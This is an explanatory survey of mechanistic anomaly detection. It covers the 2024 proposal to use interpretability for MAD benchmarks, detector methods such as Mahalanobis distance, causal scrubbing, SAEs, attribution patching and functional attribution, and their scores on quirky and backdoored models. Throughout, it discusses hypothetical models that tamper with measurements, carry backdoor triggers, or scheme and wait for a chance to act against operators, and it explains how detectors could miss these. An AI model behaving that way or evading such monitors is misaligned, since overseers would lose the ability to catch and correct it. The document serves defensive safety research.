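# Using mechanistic interpretability to solve anomaly detection benchmarks

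## Mechanistic anomaly detection and the 2024 proposal

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the attempt to flag inputs on which a neural network produces its output for unusual internal reasons. Mechanistic interpretability, a larger related field, is the study of which internal parts of a network produce its output, and how. In April 2024, Erik Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels proposed in a post on the forum LessWrong that researchers use interpretability methods to solve MAD benchmarks, and use such benchmarks to judge mechanistic explanations.

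MAD comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of AI alignment. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting at what a model internally represents when its overseers cannot check the facts for themselves. ARC hoped to define "reasons" mathematically through heuristic arguments, which are explanations that are weaker than proofs and that later considerations can overturn. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent overview by an ARC researcher, nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, and MAD is "mostly on the back burner" there. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels took an empirical route that does not depend on the definition, which is to build harder benchmarks step by step and better detectors to match.

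### What a detector has to do

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels define a MAD task by a function f, in practice a trained neural network, and two distributions of inputs, one trusted and one untrusted. The behaviour of f on trusted inputs is assumed to be normal, and the detector has to classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. The detector's builder can look inside f and has a sample of trusted inputs. They may also have untrusted inputs, but without labels showing which are anomalous. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses nearly the same set-up, except that the defender also knows nothing about the network's training process or training data, which would fit someone who downloads a model from a stranger.

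MAD is difficult in large part because the untrusted inputs have no labels. If a few thousand of them were marked "normal" or "anomalous", one could train a classifier on them, and MAD would be ordinary supervised learning. But such labels exist only for misbehaviour that somebody has already recognised. In the cases that motivate MAD, this may never have happened. A model might make its measurements look good while the underlying reality is bad, or behave well throughout training and then act against its operators once it is able to succeed. The detector therefore has to learn from trusted inputs what normal processing looks like, and then measure how far the processing of a new input departs from it.

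Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from the older field of anomaly detection by looking for anomalies in a system's mechanism. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, reads the name as "[mechanistic anomaly] detection", meaning that any tools can be used to detect these anomalies. In Daniel Filan's 2023 podcast interview, Mark Xu of ARC drew a contrast with a widget factory, which can measure its widgets and discard any that lie several standard deviations from the average. With a capable AI system, the relevant measurements may be unavailable, or the system may have corrupted them, so Xu wants to look for outliers in the kind of reasoning the system performs.

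Unusual inputs and unusual reasons can come apart in both directions. A network that has learned to add may receive numbers larger than any in its training data and still add them by the same algorithm. Xu would not want an alarm there, although the input is plainly out of the ordinary. In the other direction, a model can produce a perfectly ordinary-looking output by a route that it never used before. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives this second case a compact form. Take a model whose average loss on some reference distribution is low. A new input counts as a mechanistic anomaly when the model's loss there is low as well, but for a "different reason". (Loss is the error score that training drives down, so low loss means that the output looks fine by the trainers' own standard.)

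The original puts "different reason" in quotation marks, and the phrase has no precise definition. Suppose a model checks the date every day and plans to misbehave from day 50 on, but its training only ran to day 40. Xu hopes that an explanation of its good behaviour in training would include that the check always gave the same result, so that day 50 would break the explanation even if nobody knew what the model was about to do. He conceded that a harmless model encountering the year 2024 for the first time would also break a pattern that had held throughout training. Filan raised the opposite problem. If "the same mechanism" is broad enough to cover a person applying general reasoning to a new board game, it may also cover a schemer that was always waiting for a chance to misbehave and now has one.

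Jenner accepts some false alarms. He hopes only that every bad case involves unusual reasons and that not too many harmless cases are caught along with them. How finely to divide a network's processing into mechanisms remains an open question, and Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels call finding a definition arguably the biggest part of the problem.

### Activations, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A network's activations are the numbers its internal units take on when it processes an input. In a language model of moderate size, each layer produces a vector of several thousand activations for each word or word fragment. Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things.

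A circuit is a form of mechanistic explanation. It consists of some of the network's components, and the connections among them, that researchers claim account for some behaviour. The components might be a few attention heads, which move information between words in a language model. Interpretability researchers normally want to know what each part of a circuit does in human terms. MAD can skip that step if the circuit is enough to tell ordinary processing from unfamiliar processing, and Jenner thinks skipping it might make the problem much easier.

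Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on the activations instead. An SAE is a separate, smaller model that learns to reconstruct an activation vector from a few features in a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, in the hope that each feature will represent something recognisable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that methods of this family identify which features are active on an input but not which mechanisms are, because a mechanism resides in the network's parameters. This matters for MAD because two inputs could in principle activate much the same features while the network processes them differently.

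### The baseline and the score

An activation baseline does without any of this. It treats activations as plain vectors and looks for statistical outliers. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes two steps. First one runs the trusted inputs through the network, records the activations a at some layer, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then one scores each new input by

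d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

The covariance term rescales each direction by how much the trusted activations vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated units have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5 on trusted inputs. An input that is 5 above the mean on the first unit gets an unremarkable distance of 1, while the same shift on the second unit gives a distance of 10. The distance also accounts for correlations. If two units always rise together on trusted data, an input on which one rises and the other falls is far from the mean, even when each value is within its usual range. The formula does not use any information about how the network computes its output.

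The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input, so chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Suppose three anomalies receive the scores 9, 6 and 3, and four normal inputs receive 7, 4, 2 and 1. The anomaly at 9 scores above all four normal inputs, the one at 6 above three, and the one at 3 above two. The detector therefore orders nine of the twelve pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.75.

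AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but also makes them look somewhat better than they are. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a detector that flags 1% of normal inputs raises about a hundred false alarms for every anomaly, yet its AUROC can still be very close to 1.

Scores also depend on which data the detector can use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes two settings. An online detector learns from trusted data only and scores each new input as it arrives. An offline detector also uses the whole test set, with labels for which inputs are test and which are trusted, but not for which are anomalous. One offline method fits a Gaussian distribution to the trusted activations and another to the test activations, then scores each test input by comparing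 how likely its activations are under each.

Johnston and colleagues compare the offline setting to low-stakes use, where operators can collect misbehaviour as it occurs and improve the detector over time. The online setting corresponds to catching a failure the first time it happens. EleutherAI's *mad research update* points out that offline detection is plausibly easier when anomalies come in a few recurring kinds, because the test set then contains many examples of each. This advantage may disappear if every anomaly is of a new kind.

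### Existing benchmarks

To test a detector, researchers need cases where they know the right answer and can hide it from the detector. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels pointed to several sources of such cases that already existed in 2024.

Backdoors are the cleanest test case. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The detector receives clean inputs as trusted data and must then identify the inputs that trigger the backdoor. Christiano distinguished this from deciding whether a model has a backdoor without having a triggered input, and he expected detecting the attack itself to be "radically easier".

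Quirky language models have a similar structure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned models to answer questions as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and by a fixed, unreliable rule when it named Bob. The trusted data contain only Alice's questions, and the detector has to find Bob's. Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so checking the answers would not be enough to find them.

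Adversarial examples are inputs, usually images, altered to make a classifier get them wrong. The alteration exploits regularities that nobody deliberately trained into the network and that its makers did not know about. Ordinary images serve as the trusted data.

The fourth source is a set of measurement tampering tasks from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Johnston and colleagues, this 2023 work by Roger and colleagues includes generated stories with questions about them, and each question has a true answer and a "measurement" from a fallible heuristic. The measurement is known to match the truth on the trusted examples, and the detector has to find the test examples where it is false.

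Christiano had also suggested a test that would not require planting anything in the model, which the 2024 post listed as a benchmark still to build. A language model may write that a character answers a question wrongly because the model itself lacks the information to answer correctly, or because it represents the character as ignorant. A detector that has seen only the first kind of case should flag the second, even though the text could be the same in both.

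### What the authors proposed

"MAD using interpretability" is a three-sentence entry in the list of twelve research directions in the post by Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels. They claim that "good mechanistic interpretability should be able to solve MAD problems", and infer that MAD benchmarks might be a good way to evaluate mechanistic explanations, "at least in some aspects". They then name two projects.

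The first approach is to tackle generic MAD benchmarks with interpretability methods, comparing a detector built on a circuit or an SAE with the Mahalanobis distance and other detectors on the same inputs. The second is to design MAD-inspired benchmarks specifically for interpretability. The entry gives no design for one, but presumably the builder would choose the network, the trusted inputs and the anomalies so that the score depends on the quality of the explanation, which a generic benchmark does not guarantee. The closest thing to a worked example comes later in the post, which suggests running a simple anomaly detector on an SAE's features and seeing how much the benchmark score improves.

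The post also predicts that interpretability good enough to be useful should "quite easily" solve the kind of MAD tasks that researchers will use in the foreseeable future. The authors make an exception for extracting an unknown backdoor trigger from a model, which they think might be very difficult even with good tools.

This is a much stronger claim than that interpretability would help. An interpretability-based detector helps if it improves on what one could do without it. A rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.83 would count, but it would be poor evidence that the tool solves the task easily. Conversely, where a Mahalanobis detector already scores close to 1, an excellent explanation could solve the task but add nothing.

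The prediction is also conditional. A method that fails on MAD benchmarks does not refute it, since one can always reply that the method was not yet good enough to be useful, and the post does not set a standard for "useful". But if the prediction is right, a method that cannot solve these tasks is not yet good enough to be useful. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels did not expect the methods of 2024 to pass. They described the existing baselines as "likely much stronger than current interpretability techniques", and counted that among the attractions of the test.

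## How an explanation becomes a detector

Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels do not argue at length for their claim that good interpretability should solve MAD problems, but Jenner's introduction to MAD contains the reasoning behind it. It has four steps:

1. A good mechanistic explanation of a network on trusted data covers the parts of the network that matter there.
2. When the network produces an output by an anomalous mechanism, parts outside the explanation affect the output.
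3. The explanation therefore fails to predict what the network does on that input.
4. One can measure this failure without knowing what any of the parts mean in human terms.

If all four hold, an explanation that is accurate on trusted data also works as an anomaly detector. ARC's original plan was likewise to find the normal reason for some regularity in the training data, then test whether that reason still applies to a new input. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, many interpretability researchers assume that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, although this is largely untested. In MAD, the link between understanding and safety is at least explicit enough to examine step by step.

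### The vault and the screen

Jenner's example is SmartVault, a thought experiment from ARC's report on ELK. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating devices. A neural network predicts what a camera pointed at the diamond will show after any planned sequence of actions, and the operators choose a sequence that should keep the diamond in view. A robber can defeat this by placing a screen in front of the camera and displaying an image of the diamond on it.

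Jenner imagines a network that makes its prediction in two stages. It first computes whether the diamond in the vault is safe, stolen behind a screen, or stolen with no screen. It then converts this state into an image, and the first two states produce the same image. Suppose researchers study the network only on action sequences that they wrote themselves and know to be free of tampering. They explain the parts that matter for those predictions and leave out the rest because it never made a difference. On these sequences, the value of each explained part follows from the explained parts that feed into it. This no longer holds when there is a screen, because an unexplained part then causes the network to predict an image of a safe diamond.

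The explanation only has to give the detector a subgraph of the network. The researchers could erase every label from their diagram and still notice that an unexplained part had affected the output. One could therefore discover circuits automatically and leave them unlabelled.

### Causal scrubbing

Applying this to a real network requires a measure of how well an explanation predicts the network's behaviour. Jenner suggests causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An explanation implies that replacing certain activations with activations from other inputs won't change the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, all at once, and measures how much the behaviour changes.

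The researcher first states a hypothesis, which consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping from the simpler graph's nodes to nodes of the network. Network nodes outside the mapping count as unimportant. In one of Redwood's examples, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B whether the second is, and node D whether at least one of them is, and that the third number and node C do not matter.

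For an important node, one may substitute its activation on any input that has the same interpreted value. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so A's activation on one can stand in for its activation on the other. For an unimportant node such as C, any input will do. The algorithm applies these rules from the output backwards:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
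2. Look at the nodes that feed directly into the output. For each important one, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on that node's interpreted value. For the unimportant ones, draw a single random input and use their activations on it.
3. Treat each important node in the same way, with its newly drawn input as the reference, and continue back to the network's inputs.
4. Compute the output from this patchwork of activations and record the loss.
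5. Repeat for many reference inputs and take the average.

If the hypothesis is accurate, the average should be close to the network's ordinary loss. Redwood's researchers prefer these replacements to setting activations to zero, a common practice that can put a network in a state it never reaches on real data. An activation from another input has realistic values, and only its connection to the current input is lost.

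Jenner proposes searching for a circuit with good scrubbed loss on trusted data, then flagging any new input on which the scrubbed loss is much worse. A circuit without labels has no interpreted values to match, so scrubbing only replaces the activations of unimportant nodes, which are those outside the circuit. The circuit receives the new input, and the nodes outside it receive activations from trusted inputs. In the vault example, this removes the screen's influence, so the scrubbed network predicts an empty vault where the original predicted a diamond. If nobody knows the correct answer for the new input, one could measure the loss against the original network's output instead.

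Jenner calls this "easier said than done", since someone has to decide which circuits to search and how to search them efficiently. Scrubbing can also be slow, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Daniels, who later wrote about using causal scrubbing for MAD, knew of no published results. The recipe does not require causal scrubbing, and Jenner regards causal abstractions in general as natural candidates. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of these as faithful simplifications of a network's low-level workings.

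Even on trusted data, finding an explanation that covers the parts of a model that matter is hard. Redwood's researchers tested three claims about a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. They used a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss with the labels shuffled. One pair of claims scored 88%, another scored 84%, and all three together scored 72%. The researchers also tested a simple account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue a sequence it has already seen. It recovered only 35% of the performance, and they had to add several more pathways to reach 86%.

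Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later wrote that he did not think anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and did not expect interpretability research to produce one. Thomas Kwa asked him whether this pessimism extended to circuits without labels, which are all that MAD requires. Another commenter replied that Shlegeris probably meant explanations humans can fully understand, and had no strong opinion about unlabelled circuits. An incomplete explanation might still make a usable detector if anomalies have a higher scrubbed loss than trusted inputs do. But the more the scrubbed loss varies among trusted inputs, the larger an anomaly has to be to be detected.

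### A toy calculation

An invented example shows how an explanation's error can differ from a statistical distance. The example network has three units, s, t and u, and its output is y = max(s, t). On trusted data, s is 0 or 1 equally often, t has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and u has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The three units vary independently, and u does not affect y.

The explanation "y = s" is almost exactly right on trusted data. When s is 1, t is almost never large enough to affect the output. When s is 0, the output is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages about 0.04 if t is normally distributed. The explanation's average error is therefore about 0.02.

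For the Mahalanobis distance, note that s has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The input (0, 1, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean on s, ten on t and none on u, so its distance is √(1 + 100 + 0) ≈ 10.05. A typical trusted input has a distance of about 1.7. Here are three unusual inputs, all with the output 1:

| (s, t, u) | What is unusual | Error of "y = s" | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
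| (0, 1, 0) | t alone produces the output | 1 | 10.05 |
| (1, 0, 10) | u is extreme but has no effect | 0 | 10.05 |
| (1, 1, 0) | s and t would each produce the output | 0 | 10.05 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the same for all three inputs, so a detector built on it raises a false alarm about the harmless novelty of u in the second. The explanation's error is nonzero on the first input and zero on the second, as it should be. But it is also zero on the third, where t is just as abnormal as on the first. Causal scrubbing misses the third input too, because replacing t with a trusted value leaves the output at 1.

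How much this miss matters depends on the detector's purpose. In the vault, the third input would correspond to a robber who has put up a screen while the diamond is still there. The predicted image is correct, so the miss matters less. If the detector is meant to find every input on which the second route is active, the miss is a failure, and it could recur in the quirky datasets, which contain many questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agree.

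In a comment under ARC's original post, Christiano discussed a circuit with the same structure, which outputs 1 if either A or B is true. He knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms could produce an output and no efficient algorithm could tell which one had, and he was looking for counterexamples. But even if such an algorithm always exists, an explanation of the trusted data doesn't necessarily provide it. In the toy network, setting s to 0 would reveal the hidden route. The output then falls to about 0 on a normal input with s = 1, but stays at 1 on (1, 1, 0). This test is less reliable in networks with backup components, which can keep the output unchanged on normal inputs too.

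### Other ways to get a score

The simplest way to use an SAE is to run an outlier detector on its features, as in the 2024 post. A detector could also flag inputs whose activations the SAE reconstructs badly, since an SAE trained on normal data may have no feature for what is new about an anomaly. Sparsity may not help with this, because any autoencoder that has to compress its input gives a reconstruction error.

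An alternative is to train the SAE on trusted and untrusted data together and use the trusted inputs to establish which features are normal. The dictionary may then include features specific to the anomalies, if the data contains enough of them. The finer-grained concepts that an SAE recovers depend on its training data, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Attribution patching brings in the network's computation more directly. For a unit with activation a, it estimates the effect of changing the activation to some reference value r, such as the trusted mean, by

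effect ≈ (r − a) · ∂y/∂a.

The derivative ∂y/∂a is the rate at which the output changes with the activation, and a single backward pass computes it for every unit. The detector looks for outliers among the effects. In the toy network, the effect of u is 0 for every input, so the extreme value in (1, 0, 10) causes no alarm. On (0, 1, 0), the estimated effect of returning t to its mean is −1, which equals the true effect.

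However, the estimate is reliable only for small changes. On (1, 0.9, 0), t gets an effect of 0, because a slight change in t would not alter the output. On (1, 1.1, 0), t gets an effect of −1.1, although returning t to 0 would lower the output by only 0.1. Johnston and colleagues have compared detectors built on many kinds of such internal features.

Heuristic estimation would use a more mathematical kind of explanation. A heuristic estimator estimates a quantity such as a network's average loss by assuming the parts of the network are independent, except for correlations described in an argument. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes judging such an argument by adding the surprise in the argument itself to the surprise that remains once we have it, both measured in bits.

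ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, these outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Pointing out that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, takes 1 bit and reduces the total of explanation plus surprise to about 107 bits. Showing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits. No surprise remains, because the OR of anything and its negation is TRUE, so the total is 23 bits.

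Daniels sketches how this would work as a detector. The first step is to find an argument π under which the estimated average loss on trusted data is low. The second step is to use the same π to estimate the loss on a single new input, and to flag the input if the estimate is high. The second step is difficult because π was an argument about averages.

Suppose part of the network multiplies two activations, whose trusted means are μ₁ and μ₂ and whose deviations from those means on the new input are ε₁ and ε₂. The exact product is

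μ₁μ₂ + μ₁ε₂ + μ₂ε₁ + ε₁ε₂.

Daniels in effect proposes keeping the last term only if π tracks the correlation between the two activations. If both means are 0 and the two are almost never active together on trusted data, omitting the term makes little difference on that data. But on a new input where both equal 3, the product is 9 and the estimate is 0. This discrepancy could show up in the estimated loss. Daniels warns that he may have the details wrong. He also treats causal scrubbing as a heuristic estimator, one that needs more computation than the others he compares but works on single inputs without modification.

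### Where the argument can fail

An explanation can be accurate on trusted data and still leave out too much to catch an anomaly. Daniels traces one version of this problem to components that work against the output. Suppose that on trusted data components A and C each add 1 to the output and B subtracts 1. The output is 1, and A alone would also give 1, so a search for the shortest accurate explanation stops at A. Now suppose that on an anomalous input C is inactive and a new component D adds 1. The output is still 1, as the explanation predicts. An explanation with A, B and C would have predicted 0 and caught the anomaly.

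Redwood Research had noticed that scrubbing can overrate explanations that omit such opposing components. Its researchers suggested letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the scrubbed result most. However, Daniels notes that ARC has found this kind of debate does not converge in general.

A reader of Jenner's introduction raised a more basic objection. The network may have learned to predict what the camera will show, or what a human would believe, without ever tracking the diamond, especially if that was easier to learn. Circuit discovery would then return this "human simulator" as the explanation of normal behaviour, and the same circuit would be active when a robber puts up a screen. Causal scrubbing cannot rule this out, because it cannot separate features that always coincide in the dataset, as "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" do on tamper-free data.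 The reader suggested that a human could look for suspicious features in the circuit, but that would require the human interpretation that MAD was meant to avoid.

Jenner agreed that he had glossed over an important difficulty, but replied that MAD can still help where humans are able to check for tampering with enough effort, because they could collect trusted data broad enough to make flagging everything outside it acceptable. Where humans cannot check, the detector has to generalise from easy trusted cases to harder ones, and Jenner conceded that this requires something more. He suggested that it could be interpretability, or a fine-tuning method from Redwood's work on measurement tampering that relies on assumptions about what networks tend to learn. He was "far from confident" that approaches like Redwood's would work, but thought that solving measurement tampering through interpretability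 was speculative too.

Ramana Kumar had made a related point in a comment on ARC's post. A network's internal representation of "the diamond stays where it is" might differ subtly from the human concept, so the explanation could still hold on an input where the diamond is gone. Christiano answered that the detector should consider every part of the explanation that is sufficient for the training data, and raise an alarm if any of them fails on the new input. He did not think Kumar's scenario was possible, but wanted to see a concrete example. Kumar doubted that one could exist even in principle, because it would need a network that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies, and he thought these conditions contradicted each other. He therefore called the approach unfalsifiable.

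The same reason may also explain both normal and anomalous behaviour, as in Filan's example of a schemer that was always waiting for its chance. Vikrant Varma had raised this with Christiano as a counterexample, because the deceptive reasoning would already be part of the explanation of the training data.

Christiano replied, much as Xu did with the date check, that the model's decision to tell the truth never changes in training, so one can replace it with a constant and still explain all of the training behaviour. When the decision changes on a new input, this simplified explanation fails and the detector flags the input. Jenner similarly requires the explanation to include why the model expects a given output to serve its goals, which should include the model's belief about whether it can take over.

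This is a good reply if one can find the part of the network where the decision is made and hold it fixed. As Xu conceded, the method also raises a false alarm whenever a harmless variable that was constant on trusted data changes.

The last objection, from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that SAEs identify active features, not active mechanisms. An SAE with one feature for each unit of the toy network would register the extreme value of u in (1, 0, 10), but its list of active features would not show that u is unused. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found features with a clear meaning in small models trained on formal languages, but intervening on those features did not have the intended effects. A modified training objective did produce features with predictable effects in that setting.

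A detector could still work without causal features, as long as its features behave differently on anomalies. A feature that only correlates with an unusual mechanism would be enough. Even when no single feature is new, a combination of features that never occurs on trusted data might reveal the anomaly. But a detector that relies on such correlations no longer works by finding where an explanation's predictions fail. It is an activation baseline in different coordinates, and experiments would have to show whether those coordinates are better.

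## How interpretability-based detectors have scored

Johnston and colleagues ran the kind of comparison that the 2024 post had called for, testing detectors built on attribution patching and SAEs against activation baselines on the same models and questions. On average, the interpretability-based detectors did about as well as the baselines. A newer method that perturbs a model's weights has beaten activation baselines by a wide margin on backdoors, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

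### Easy questions for training, hard ones for testing

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the quirky datasets. They report scores for ten datasets, five of which are arithmetic. The other five cover city populations, city hemispheres, science questions (SciQ), text sentiment, and natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one statement follows from another.

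Each question has a difficulty rating. The trusted data contain Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, while the test data contain both characters' questions from the hardest quarter. A detector that flags Alice's questions just because they are hard will therefore score badly.

In the original version of the task, a detector could succeed by noticing that a prompt did not contain the name "Alice". EleutherAI reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version in 2023. To remove the shortcut, Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. Four of the Alice-like names appear in the trusted data, and the test prompts use other names. With this change, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did much worse on many datasets and better only on modular addition.

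### What the detectors measure

Every main detector in the comparison turns an input into a list of numbers for each layer, then measures how unusual that list is compared with those for trusted inputs. The activation baseline uses the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to.

The two main ways of scoring a list are the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF compares how densely the trusted points surround a new point with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. It works better when the trusted data fall into several clusters, because the Mahalanobis distance relies on a single mean and covariance, which describe such data poorly.

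The attribution detector uses attribution patching to estimate how much setting each attention head to its mean activation would change the gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". This gives one number per head in each layer.

The probe-shift detector adds a probe, a simple classifier trained on trusted data to predict the model's answer from the activations at an intermediate layer. Attribution patching then estimates how much changing earlier parts of the network would reduce the probe's accuracy. The hope is presumably that Bob's answers depend on those earlier parts in a way that was absent from the trusted data.

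EleutherAI tested SAEs only on Llama. Its 2024 research update describes SAEs at two of the model's layers, trained on the base model before any quirky fine-tuning. EleutherAI used them to compute two anomaly scores. One counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on trusted data. The other is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features.

### The scores

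These are the mean AUROCs of the online detectors, with scores combined across layers:

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | LOF | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | LOF | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | LOF | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |
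| SAE | Count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| SAE | Mahalanobis without correlations | not tested | 0.729 |

On Mistral, the scores for activations, attribution and probe shift are too close to rank. Attribution and probe shift have slightly higher averages than activations, but the activation average leaves out the squaring dataset, on which the other two score about 0.97. On the nine datasets that all three share, the LOF averages are 0.846 for activations, 0.837 for attribution and 0.838 for probe shift. Without modular addition, on which Mistral did not learn to treat the two characters differently, attribution is ahead of activations by 0.831 to 0.827.

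The Llama averages have a similar problem. They include three datasets (NLI, SciQ and hemisphere) on which Llama did not learn the intended difference between Alice and Bob, so there may be nothing to detect. Without them, the best average is 0.857 for activations, 0.848 for probe shift, 0.846 for SAEs and 0.829 for attribution. The activation baseline still comes first, but the SAE is only about 0.01 behind.

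The averages also combine very different tasks. On Llama's arithmetic datasets, the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the SAE's count of new features both score between 0.96 and 1, so the SAE has little room to improve on the Mahalanobis distance. On the population dataset, where Llama did learn the quirk, the same two detectors score 0.491 and 0.481, which is no better than guessing.

Access to the unlabelled test set helped much more than any interpretability method did. The best offline detector, quantum entropy, rescales the test activations by the trusted covariance and finds the direction in which they vary most. If many of the test questions are Bob's, this direction may separate them from Alice's. The detector's score combines the distance along this direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Using only activations, it averages 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. In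 its first update of 2024, EleutherAI also tried the method on Mistral with attribution, which reached at most 0.840, and with probe shift, which reached 0.864.

That update gives the online Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations an average of 0.871, but the later paper gives 0.816 and does not explain the change. Attribution with LOF barely moved, from 0.849 to 0.850. Plain activations beat every interpretability-based detector in the online setting in the earlier results, but the two approaches are roughly level in the later ones.

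EleutherAI then moved on to Llama and found the results discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets, but detection failed even on some where Llama was unambiguously quirky. EleutherAI concluded that models might develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods could not reliably detect, and gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority.

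### Where attribution patching helped

Johnston and colleagues also compared AUROCs to check whether different detectors succeed on the same datasets and layers. The correlation between the Mahalanobis detector on activations and the SAE's count of new features was 0.99. Attribution with LOF had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis baseline.

Each data point in these correlations is a detector's score on one dataset at one layer. A correlation of 0.99 means that the SAE did well where the baseline did well, but the two could still make mistakes on different questions. A high correlation is also easier to get when some datasets score near 1 and others near 0.5, as they do here. Still, the SAE did not succeed on any dataset where the raw activations had failed. A normalising flow, another learned transformation of the activations, also gave almost the same results as the raw activations.

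One possible reason is that the SAEs were trained before the models became quirky, so they could not have learned a feature for Bob's way of answering. Before running the test, EleutherAI had considered another possibility, that a model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers to every question and choose between them at the end. The active features could then be much the same for both characters, although intervening on them would have different effects, which neither SAE score measures.

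Attribution measures effects on the output, and it sometimes worked where activations did not. The clearest case is NLI on Mistral, where attribution with LOF scored 0.957 and activations with LOF scored 0.513. Quantum entropy scored 0.814 there, even with access to the test set. On Llama's sentiment dataset, probe shift scored 0.741 and attribution 0.659, while neither activation detector scored above 0.541. The reverse was much less common, but on Mistral's sentiment dataset, activations scored 0.658 and attribution 0.432, which is worse than chance.

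The NLI result fits the argument for attribution based on the toy network, where a change in activations triggers no alarm if it doesn't affect the output. NLI questions contain varied text, so much of the variation in activations might be irrelevant to the choice between Alice's and Bob's rules. This is only a guess, because the researchers did not trace which heads produced the result.

Combining attribution with activations did not help on Mistral, though it should if the two succeed on different datasets. EleutherAI tried two ways of combining them with the Mahalanobis distance. Joining the two lists of numbers gave an average of 0.850, and averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.843. Activations alone scored 0.871 in the same set of experiments.

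The results for individual datasets suggest why. The joined list scored much like activations alone, near-perfect on arithmetic but only 0.468 on NLI. A layer has thousands of activations and only a few dozen attention heads, so the activations probably outweighed the attribution effects. Averaging the scores preserved attribution's success on NLI, at 0.909, but lowered the score on multiplication from 1.000 to 0.896 and on hemisphere from 0.988 to 0.851. A better combination would have to rely on whichever signal works better for each dataset, which is hard to learn without labelled anomalies.

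The toy network also gave reason to think that detectors based on effects might miss anomalies when the normal and abnormal routes give the same answer. On average this did not happen. Attribution with LOF on Mistral scored 0.844 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.840 where they disagree. In the NLI results from the first update, the score was lower when the answers agree, as expected (0.930 against 0.989), but the detector still found most of those anomalies.

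The team also briefly tested adversarial images. A Mahalanobis detector on activations scored around 0.8 on a standard image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images. Attribution did slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier.

### Functional attribution

At the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani presented a detector that does not use activations at all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* starts from influence functions, which researchers normally use to estimate how a training example affected a model's behaviour. The new method asks instead how strongly the model's behaviour on a test input is tied to its behaviour on trusted inputs. It works as follows:

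1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps, each partly random. The loss on a separate set of clean samples guides the steps, and a pull towards the original weights keeps them nearby.
2. After each step, record the model's loss on every trusted input and every test input. The loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's own answer, so the test inputs need no labels.
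3. For each test input, compute the correlation between its series of losses and that of each trusted input.
4. Average these correlations. A low average means that trusted behaviour does not account for the output, and the detector flags the input.

If an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, damaging its wing detector will raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes together. If a backdoor trigger makes the classifier call some other picture an aeroplane, the loss on that picture depends on different weights and changes independently.

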